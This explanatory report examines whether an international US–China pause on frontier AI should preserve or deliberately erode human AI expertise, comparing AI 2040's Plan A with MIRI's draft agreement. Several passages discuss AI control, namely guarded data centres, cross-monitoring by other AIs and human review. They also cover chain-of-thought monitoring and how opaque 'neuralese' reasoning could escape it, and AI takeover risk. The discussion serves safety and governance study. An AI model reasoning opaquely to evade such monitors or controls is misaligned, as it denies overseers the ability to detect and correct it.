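# Preserving or eroding AI expertise under an international pause

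## What remains usable during a pause on frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China, train them. A pause is an agreed halt, for a fixed or open period, to training or researching AI systems beyond a set limit. If the two states agreed to a pause and the large training runs stopped, thousands of engineers would still know how to carry out such a run and could start again if a government told them to. The two states would therefore have to decide what happens to that know-how or accept the consequences of leaving it unsettled.

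Stewardship means deliberately keeping AI expertise alive, visibly and at roughly the same level on both sides, so that neither side has to fear a surprise and safety research still has competent people. Engineered decay means writing terms into the treaty to make expertise fade, such as research bans, the dispersal of teams or the deletion of models, so that a cheat needs longer to build what the treaty forbids. Few authors use either label. Many propose rules about chips or research without arguing for the effect those rules would have on people.

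### What a training run needs

Training a model means running an enormous calculation that adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training requires specialised chips and the electricity to power them. It also requires methods, data, earlier models to build on and test against, and a team that has trained models before.

Pause proposals tend to start with chips because they are the easiest part of AI development to count. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and one company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. The paper also rules out secret plants for frontier AI chips today because they would be too large and complex to hide.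 Even an open plant typically takes three to five years to build. Large training runs would also be hard to hide, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes.

People could keep their chips under a limit on computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a scheme in which inspectors check that chips are used only for permitted work, such as inference (running a finished model to answer requests), and not for large-scale training. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a more drastic scheme, a "hardwired" pause of perhaps ten years in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, said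 in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips would run existing models very efficiently but have no practical use for training new ones. Existing models would stay in service under both schemes.

Better methods can weaken a limit on chips. Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, so, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges, chip monitoring cannot rule out progress on algorithms in a secret data centre. A state could do the forbidden research on a small hidden cluster and save the results for a large run on its monitored one. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a given system requires, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that obtaining chips outside an agreement gets easier as that number falls. A pause on computing power alone could therefore leave a state closer to a forbidden system after five years than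 at the start, even with the same number of chips.

Stored training data remains usable under a cap on training computation, and people can keep improving it. Stopping them would require a separate rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists one under which developers would log their training data and reviewers would check it against the research restrictions.

Existing AI models now do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report of June 2026, states that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. The report also describes Claude fixing a training problem. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible, a job that would normally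 have taken two to three days. These are a company's figures about its own product, and Anthropic adds that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. Even if the claims are heavily discounted, they present a problem for engineered decay, because a pause that lets people keep running today's models on permitted chips also preserves some of the engineering skill.

Some of a practised team's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and pass it on in person, and that documents do not fully capture it. For example, a leading chip plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that its owner still needs specialised, hard-to-replicate expertise to tune the process until enough chips work for the plant to be profitable. In model training, the nearest equivalent is probably what Anthropic calls research taste: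 knowing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end.

Secret knowledge differs from tacit knowledge, though the two are easily confused. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, lists blog posts, spies and San Francisco house parties among the routes by which American methods reach Chinese laboratories. A method that a competent stranger can pick up at a party is unpublished, not tacit. Dispersing a team could spread such secrets further, even though it might destroy the team's tacit skill.

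On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the pretraining of its next flagship model (the longest and most expensive stage) by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that dozens of engineers had already moved from extending capabilities to safety, monitoring and safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that more than 100 others were to follow, including leaders of capabilities work. Six weeks at one company cannot show whether skill fades over a decade, but the case does show that, by default, a halt stops the training run and leaves almost everything else in place, including the people who would restart it, who stay in the same organisation doing related work.

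### Latent capability, breakout time and the response window

Latent capability is what a state could build if it left the agreement, given its chips, models, methods and people. Breakout time is how long the state would take to obtain a forbidden system after deciding to break the agreement. The concept is best known in arms control from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time depends on latent capability and on where the treaty sets its limit. The same laboratory might need a month to reach a system slightly over the limit and three years to reach one far beyond it.

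The other side does not get the whole of that time. It has to notice first, and then it has to agree on a response and carry it out. The response window is what remains:

response window = breakout time − detection delay − delay in acting

In an example with invented numbers, a state that decides to cheat needs 12 months to break out. Its rival takes 4 months to notice and another 3 to act, so the response window is 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 months. If expertise has faded and breakout takes 18 months, the same delays leave a window of 11 months, so a 50% longer breakout more than doubles the window. But if the experts have also scattered into ordinary jobs, where intelligence services find them harder to follow, detection might take 10 months. The window would then be 5 months again, and the loss of expertise would have given the rival no extra time to respond.

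Letting expertise decay helps only if it adds more to breakout time than it adds to the delays in detection and response. Stewardship leaves breakout time shorter, so it has to make detection or response faster by at least as much.

The relation best fits a covert project, a secret programme that continues forbidden development during the pause. In a deal breakdown, the open collapse or decline of the agreement, there is little to detect because both sides know that development is resuming. Which side was ahead at that point matters most.

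### Decay by design, by side effect and by neglect

When people say that expertise would decay under a pause, they may have any of three quite different processes in mind.

A pause agreement can have the stated aim of eroding AI expertise. In that case, if teams are as skilled as ever after ten years, its terms have failed.

The loss of expertise can also be a side effect that the drafters foresee and accept. A ban on research into better methods is clearly meant to stop the hidden-cluster problem described above. Researchers who are not allowed to practise will presumably get worse at the work, but the ban would serve its main purpose even if they kept all their skills. The MIRI agreement, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team that restricts research as well as training, would erode expertise in this way whether or not its drafters wanted it to.

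Expertise can also erode without anyone deciding that it should, as funding disappears, engineers take other jobs and students choose other fields. This could easily happen in a ten-year hardwired pause, because the pause acts on hardware and an engineer who is 30 when it begins will be at least 40 at the next frontier run. Some countries are also likely to neglect their expertise more than others. A government that quietly pays to keep its best teams together will lose less than one that lets them disperse, and it will break no rule unless the treaty has a clause about people.

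If an old weapons programme lost its skills because the money ran out, that shows such skills can fade, but not that a treaty can make them fade on schedule or on both sides at once.

### Equal capability and preserved capability

Stewardship, as defined above, means both preserving capability and keeping it roughly equal. A pause can easily achieve one without the other.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. Following includes distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and copying efficiency gains that someone else has already proven. The estimate comes from an analysis of a slowdown by the United States alone, so it applies only roughly to a treaty. Still, it suggests that a simple freeze would preserve different skills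 in each country. American laboratories would keep the ability to advance the frontier. Chinese laboratories would keep some of that ability and a good deal of skill at catching up, which is less useful to a covert project trying to build a system nobody has built yet. The gap might also shrink during the pause without anyone deciding to close it, as the laboratories that are behind finish absorbing what the leaders had already released.

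Reaching equality would also require sharing methods, holding the leader back, or letting the follower catch up before the pause begins. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for a verified US-China slowdown, would keep research public. Prominent American proposals would instead keep the US ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown could allow time for safety work without giving up the American lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants to extend that lead to gain more time and leverage for managing the risks. Both would move skilled people to safety work when the risks require it, which would probably maintain their skills. Neither proposal calls for parity with China, so neither is a case for stewardship in the full sense.

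### The politics of 2026

No state has agreed to a pause, but the idea became much more central to the debate in 2026, starting with a post by Anthropic on 4 June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the post's central request, that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to an AFP report on Channels TV, a pause would require several major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control because training is easier to hide than a missile silo.

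In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, which could but need not include a pause. Amodei wrote in a September essay that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came somewhat closer to supporting a pause that month. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he proposed common limits that developers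 would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, but he named no initial limit or date.

Governments have done less. After a state visit in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the November round in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda covering best practices for testing advanced models, human control, and the incident channel (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

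At Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global AI rules while President Xi urged safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when talks on them would begin. Bessent described the most specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

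None of the wording quoted from either government mentions researchers, teams or know-how. The nearest official act in 2026 was unrelated to a pause. In June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order restricted who could use the models but did not affect what anyone knows about building them.

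## The case for keeping both sides equally capable

Plan A comes closest to stewardship of the proposals described so far. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets it out as a year-by-year scenario, which the project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at essentially every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the project, wrote *AI 2040* with Thomas Larsen and four others. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

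Plan A is mostly a slowdown, although Semafor described it as a temporary pause of frontier research. Large-scale research stops for about six months in 2029, and capabilities stop rising around 2035. In between, companies keep training stronger models under a limit that the two governments raise together, so expertise survives mainly because people keep using it.

### Plan A step by step

The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not one of the six authors, walks through the scenario in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, an American president proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI jointly. The authors think China would plausibly accept, because its leaders also fear that AI is moving too fast and because enforced parity benefits the country that is behind.

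The two governments first require the few firms that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the factories. Chips already sold are harder to account for, but most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records can help locate many of the others. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of them. The rest could supply a covert programme. Owners then move their declared chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop.

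The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, describes the six-month halt of 2029, when both states ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which separates two types of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, and only the models' outputs may leave. Research data centres handle training and experiments. Technology companies still own and operate these, several to a campus, while American and Chinese auditors make sure each company logs what it does.

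Nearly all the code, experiments and documentation in the research centres become public. The model weights stay inside, along with much of the training data and some of the settings, and not even the company's own staff can look at them directly. To stop anyone from smuggling the weights out, the centres cap outgoing information at about one megabyte per second. People bid for that bandwidth at auction, and a free public database receives a copy of whatever they take out. Anyone may also buy computing time in a research centre and get the same access as a company researcher. A buyer could run experiments on a half-trained model, watch the error curves during training, or ask an AI to do an analysis.

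In the early 2030s the two countries start raising AI capabilities again. Existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train the models, both governments raise the capability ceiling at the same time and rate, and everyone in the world can use the results. Regulators hold back algorithmic progress, so most of the improvement has to come from more chips, which are easier to guard than ideas.

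*Plan A by AI 2040* places the next stop around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. Very large numbers of AI systems at that level then work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Alexander writes of roughly ten years of such work, although the scenario allows only about five. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to set policy. Work towards superintelligence restarts soon afterwards. Alexander says that this happens quickly only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs asked for time until 2100, people should agree. *Plan A by AI 2040* avoids claiming that the handover would be wise.

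### Which provisions preserve skill and which close the gap

The open research centres would do the most to keep people in practice. Anyone able to pay could run experiments on frontier models there and work out why they failed, which builds tacit skill that reading published code does not. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, only a small fraction of the people qualified to do alignment research could see the latest models and evidence in 2026. The others worked at lagging companies, non-profits and universities. The supplement says it would let them in to get more alignment research done. Keeping a workforce in practice is not among the eight benefits it lists for transparency, so this half of stewardship is a side effect of Plan A rather than a reason given for it.

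*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes an interview with Kokotajlo, whose plan includes the principle that several companies in several countries should reach comparable capability. Published algorithms let the followers catch up, and the slow pace gives them time. The main worry is concentrated power. If AI systems become better than people at everything, whoever controls the best ones could dominate everyone else. A company or a country's own government could do this as easily as a foreign rival. *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that when capabilities rise steeply enough, even a small early lead can quickly become overwhelming.

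Parity also gives China a reason to sign the agreement. It probably makes inspection more effective too, since an inspector who has never trained a frontier model may not recognise a suspicious log. The transparency supplement makes a similar point about companies, which know enough to spot a competitor's recklessness and have a motive to report it. The plan extends parity to economic growth as well. Alexander calculates that if the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. The scenario therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor.

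But the levelling would be incomplete. Much of the training data stays hidden, so a company that is unusually good at preparing data would keep part of its advantage.

Some skills might also fade. Plan A's main protection against leaks to covert projects is to prevent new algorithmic secrets from arising, and companies have less reason to look for a better method when every competitor can copy it the same day. Engineers who run large training jobs would still get plenty of practice, but researchers who invent new methods might get much less. Those researchers would not necessarily leave, though. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan reported that someone on the commenter's podcast had argued to Romeo Dean, one of the six authors, that the freedom to publish attracts researchers, as it did at DeepMind and the early OpenAI. Dean found this compelling and conceded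 that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. This supports the case for stewardship, but it also means that people would keep looking for better methods unless a regulator stopped them.

Another commenter doubted that regulators could manage it and invented a story to show why. An Indian company publishes a paper about a new dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct what the company did. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it makes any progress with its Indian counterpart, a European company and two American ones have apparently copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter expects such a system to slow progress by a factor of two at most, with the advantage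 going to companies and countries that bend the rules. The story isn't evidence of how real regulators would behave, but it illustrates that Plan A's parity depends on a published record good enough for a competitor to repeat the work.

A commenter in the same discussion proposed a variant that would preserve different skills. Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve as fast as the shortage allowed, which the commenter thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. People who invent efficient methods would stay busy, while those who specialise in very large training runs would have little to do. Two agreements presented as preserving expertise could therefore leave a country with quite different abilities.

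Parity also has a political drawback. The transparency supplement predicts that leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would oppose publishing everything, because doing so would help their competitors. Amodei's and IFP's proposals to keep the American lead support this prediction.

### What safety research needs from a slowdown

Plan A's defenders care less about how long a slowdown lasts than about what people do during it. One of the six authors argues that five well-used years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than ten years spent waiting at a low level of capability.

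The argument starts from the premise that solving alignment might take the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, which no plausible number of human researchers could complete during a treaty. A large population of capable AI systems could perhaps do that much research in time. To get their help, developers would have to let capabilities rise until the systems are useful, and then stop while people can still contain them.

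Safety research also has to study the right kind of AI. If the world had paused before 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, safety researchers could have spent years on older designs and then had to throw most of their results away. The same might happen to someone who spends the 2030s studying the models of 2026. This part of the argument is much weaker if findings carry over well from one generation to the next, and Plan A says only that the transfer might be low.

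A slowdown can also make it practical to build AI in a safer but less efficient way. The lost efficiency is known as a safety tax. For example, current models often reason in words before they answer, and a monitor can check this chain of thought for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers instead, sometimes called neuralese, might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. In a race, a company that refuses to use neuralese risks losing to one that uses it. Under a verified agreement, both sides could ban it and make up the lost performance with more chips. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, public research would strengthen the ban because each company could see that its competitors were not working on neuralese, and would gain no lasting advantage from being the first to do so.

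All of this requires skilled people. Somebody has to choose which problems the AI systems work on and tell a real result from a convincing fake. Regulators have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, whether to allow a new architecture, and whether a line of safety research is worth the capability gains it brings. Today, outsiders can get much of the information they need only from the companies' own staff, who have an obvious conflict of interest. *Total research transparency would be nice* reports a friend's comparison of this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

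The need for human experts might shrink once AI systems match them, which in Plan A happens around 2035. But people could not yet trust those systems, and Alexander admits that the AIs meant to make AI safe may not be safe themselves. Plan A relies at this stage on control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if its goals are bad. The systems stay in guarded data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and human monitors examine anything suspicious. Other people and AIs constantly attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. A country whose AI engineers had spent ten years doing other work would probably struggle to staff such an operation.

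Having capable models and skilled staff does not guarantee that anyone will use them for safety. Under full transparency, a company that discovers a safety technique gives it to its competitors for free. Plan A suggests government subsidies, or temporary rights that would let the inventor deploy stronger models than others. *A short summary of AI 2040* still finds these incentives inadequate, because the plan can succeed only by solving alignment. The project's own supplement lists as another drawback that companies might avoid research likely to embarrass them, such as tests that catch their models misbehaving, because they could no longer keep the results private.

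### One author's odds of a great future

The author who made the argument about well-used time also gave personal estimates of the chance of a "great future" in three cases:

| Case | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A well-executed ten-year Plan A that follows the scenario | 95% |
| A ten-year uniform cap on computing power, with no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are one author's judgments, and the other five may not share them. By these estimates, a simple cap improves the odds by 30 percentage points and good management adds another 45, so how well a slowdown is run matters more than whether it happens. The author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none, but warns that a badly run one could do harm by using up the political will for a pause and any lead over other developers, while chips accumulate for a faster race later.

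The comparison is less informative about expertise than it looks. The 95% is for Plan A carried out well, whereas the 50% is for a crude cap in a world where nobody can tell safety research from capabilities research. The same author sees a serious risk that an agreement would break down, so the chance of a great future from attempting Plan A must be lower than 95%.

The 45 points also reflect every other difference between the two cases, including better regulation and years of help from expert-level AI, so nobody can say how many of them come from keeping people skilled. A uniform cap differs from engineered decay because it leaves researchers free to work on methods. The author doesn't estimate the odds under a ban on research, the estimate an advocate of decay would want.

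### Resuming after a pause

Development is expected to resume eventually under all these plans. Plan A schedules it, and the MIRI agreement, whose full text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, would last only until people can develop superintelligence safely. An agreement may also end before anyone wants it to, which *Introducing Plan A* ranks as the biggest danger of going too slowly.

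If the pause ends in an orderly way, someone has to decide when to end it. In practice, that means judging a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to build or use. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, decisions about when to pause and when to hand over to AI depend strongly on the state of safety work. An official who has never trained a model could read a safety case, but people who have seen similar systems fail are more likely to find its flaws. After a long halt, there might be few such people left, and the first new frontier training run would be done by a team that had never done one.

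This is a good argument against letting all expertise disappear, but Plan A barely tests it. The 2029 halt lasts six months, which is too short for an experienced team to forget much. The stop that begins around 2035 lasts longer, but AI systems as capable as the best human experts work throughout it and hold much of the responsibility by the restart. No human team returns to frontier training after ten idle years. That problem would arise under a strict pause on research or the hardwired pause on chips.

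The same question came up in the exchange under MIRI's announcement of its draft. Supporters of Plan A prefer to raise capabilities gradually now, because a thirty-year halt might end in a sudden rush. A critic answered that anyone able to choose a gradual rise today could choose one in thirty years. That is true if governments remain in charge when the halt ends and have people who know how to go slowly. The argument doesn't hold if the agreement collapses, and the experience that would help skilled teams resume carefully would then also let them resume fast.

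A commenter defending Plan A under the AI Futures Project's announcement also argued that, even if a halt were followed by a slow restart, the world would have gained much less from the halt if nobody had advanced AI or used it heavily in the meantime. By this argument, a treaty would have to allow progress beyond today's models, not just keep engineers in practice on them.

### The dispute with MIRI's supporters

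The sharpest disagreement under MIRI's announcement was over the proposed restrictions on research. A defender of Plan A called a ban on AI research a mistake because it would badly slow work on alignment. The defender argued that, besides time, this work benefits from money, talent, computing power and smarter AI systems, which researchers can both use as assistants and study. In the defender's view, researchers should therefore find out what they can do safely and work on the most capable models that pose minimal risk.

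The defender acknowledged that separating alignment research from capabilities research is a frightening task to give governments, which are often bad at such things, but did not explain how they would get better at it. Plan A requires them to do it well. If regulators cannot tell the two apart, either capabilities work will get around the limits through the exceptions for safety work, or regulators will refuse everything and the result will resemble the crude cap that one of the plan's authors rates at 50%.

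One reply was that the MIRI agreement could allow exceptions too. Suppose a safety team at DARPA, the US military's research agency, needs to run an experiment that exceeds the permitted computing power. The team would petition the international governing body, independent researchers would confirm that the work can't be done another way, and the body would commission a data centre for it. On this view, the two plans differ mainly in whether such work is routine or exceptional.

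Allowing exceptions answers the charge that a ban would make all large safety experiments impossible, but it assumes that there will still be experts. Both the applicants and the reviewers would have to understand frontier AI, perhaps fifteen years into a halt that had kept everyone else from practising. An exception would also give one country's team experience that the other side lacked, unless Chinese researchers joined it or got their own data centre. The critic does not discuss either problem. A governing body that granted enough exceptions to solve both would be preserving expertise on both sides. The defender of Plan A made the related point in the thread that once the body starts approving development, the world is more or less back in Plan A.

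The other, more fundamental reply comes from sceptics of Plan A, who believe that an AI able to do the hard parts of safety research would already be too dangerous to trust. If so, Plan A loses its main source of labour, and its gradual scaling leads towards the danger it is supposed to avoid. The defender thought that people could plausibly control even moderately superhuman systems, at least in some fields, and get vital work out of them, but did not claim to be confident. If this failed, Plan A would fall back on other approaches, such as enhancing human intelligence. Neither side explained how anyone could tell in advance when a model would become useful enough to help but too dangerous to keep.

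The sceptics' reply also leaves open what should happen to human expertise. If AI systems cannot do the hard work, people will have to, which seems to be a reason to keep them skilled. A commenter under the Plan A announcement argued that the safety research worth doing is the kind done at MIRI and by the researchers John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes, which will have almost no use for large amounts of computing power for another few decades. If so, the skills needed for safety are largely separate from those needed to build frontier models, and a treaty could protect the safety skills while letting the model-building skills fade. But if safety work has to happen on frontier models, as Plan A holds, losing the model-building skills would damage it. Even so, a Plan A co-author told the commenter that a full stop was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

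## The case for letting expertise fade

Limits on chips become less effective as AI methods improve, so MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restricting research as well. It cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If the trend continued, inspectors would have to find and monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's to keep the same level of assurance.

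The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, unmonitored. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) On that trend, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would exceed it. The drafters expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually. They aren't sure anyone could monitor those, and they don't think anyone should.

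Progress also sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators could anticipate a steady decline in the computation needed, but a jump might give them little warning. Researchers might also find a quite different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than current methods do.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) argued that a treaty has to limit both chips and research. A lasting halt would therefore have to stop the experiments and exchanges through which methods improve. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted penalties for sharing new knowledge between researchers, and bans on founding AI laboratories or raising more money for existing ones. The commenter pointed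 out that Google gave the transformer away by publishing it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it.

How much a research ban would add to a limit on chips depends on how much progress people can make with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations. Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding every cluster that small. But a participant in the Plan A discussion attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to methods that depend on scale, and industry practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Both figures could be right, because half of the ideas might account for a tenth of the gains. The more progress depends on scale, the more of it a limit on chips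 would stop without a research ban.

### What the MIRI agreement bans and allows

The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ operations | Ban, with possible exceptions |
| Further training of an older model above 10²³ operations | Ban, with possible exceptions |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
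| Training below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents | Owner must keep it in a declared facility and accept monitoring |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models but would find a forbidden run impractically slow. The upper limit of 10²⁴ is strict, since DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation and developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The drafters describe all their figures as best guesses.

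The MIRI agreement would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into ways of evading the agreement's limits, such as spreading training across many sites. It would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips and into faster or more efficient chip designs. A research division within the agreement's technical body would classify this work as either prohibited or controlled. States would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Controlled research could continue, but the state would have to monitor it and let the division review it.

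The draft does not settle which topics would be prohibited and which only controlled, and the division could reclassify topics later. That classification probably matters more for expertise than any of the numerical limits. A treaty with a short list of prohibited topics and a long list of controlled ones would keep many experts practicing their skills.

The draft encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the research does not advance general capabilities. The technical body can also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits. In his talk, Scher imagined OpenAI giving up frontier training to work only on products, with inspectors inside the company.

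Much ordinary engineering skill would survive under these terms, because engineers could still train medical models with approved methods or keep large services running. But 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in less than 12 days, so outside the exceptions nobody would practise months-long training runs on tens of thousands of chips. Researchers who invent new methods would lose even more practice.

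### Lost skill as a side effect

The MIRI agreement restricts research to stop progress towards superintelligence and to keep violations detectable, not to erode expertise. Its ban on teaching comes closest to doing that deliberately, because a subject that nobody may teach eventually runs out of experts. However, the agreement's stated reason for banning so many kinds of help is that a company might otherwise split a project between several countries so that no state was clearly responsible for stopping it.

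Other terms depend on experts still being around. Each country needs an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and gives them a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. The drafters also suggest incentives for experts who lose their jobs, modelled on the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. They want governments to recruit and train people for monitoring, threat evaluation and safety research. They seem willing to lose some frontier skill but hope that several related skills will grow.

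The drafters address breakout time through hardware. The United States and China could cap annual chip production so that neither builds up enough capacity to break out quickly. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The withdrawal clause has no similar requirement for researchers. The drafters also considered eliminating AI chips and the industry that makes them, which might force a cheating state to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI services.

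### How much research a ban might stop

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher estimates that an agreement would cut total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its previous level. The ban would make the work a crime, possibly punishable by prison, and would probably give it a serious stigma. Scher expects most people and companies to obey the law and investors to pull out. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

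If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the efficiency gain that now takes one year would take 10 to 100 years. At the current pace, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years; with the ban, it would take at least 25 years to reach that point. These figures rest on a guess, and progress might slow much less than effort does, especially if the most capable people carry on.

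Total effort also doesn't show which groups have stopped work. A law-abiding company would stop almost completely, but a government's covert team would have no reason to fear its own police. Worldwide effort could fall by 95% without any reduction in the project that is most important for the treaty to prevent.

Scher's estimate is about effort, which can fall much faster than ability. A researcher who leaves the field stops contributing at once but can still do the work for some time. Advocates of engineered decay also need to show that ability declines after effort does, and the estimate provides no evidence of that.

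### Dispersing teams and deleting models

Another commenter under the Plan A announcement went well beyond MIRI's proposal, in response to the objection that a long pause will eventually collapse and the race will resume at great speed. China and the American allies would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the plants that make them, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment that builds those machines. They would also disperse the teams at all these companies "so institutional knowledge is lost". This is engineered decay, because the loss of expertise is a stated aim. Governments would then only have to watch for new plants, which the commenter thought much easier than policing algorithms.

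The plan would disperse people who make chips and chipmaking machines but leave AI researchers alone. That may be sensible. Chipmaking depends heavily on tacit skill, so rebuilding it would take time, and a rebuilt plant would be hard to hide, so others could notice the work while it was under way. The commenter expected a stock market crash and large compensation payments but no huge effects outside the AI industry. This looks optimistic, since the MIRI agreement's drafters point out that some of the same production processes also make smartphone chips.

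A member of the Plan A team replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but described how it could go wrong if a covert project kept 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, those chips would bring little strategic advantage because the open programmes would have far more. Under the commenter's plan, the covert project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient by 2040 and be only a few years from fully automating AI research, while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart development. Dispersing the teams would have slowed everyone else's response but done little to hinder the covert project, which already had the chips.

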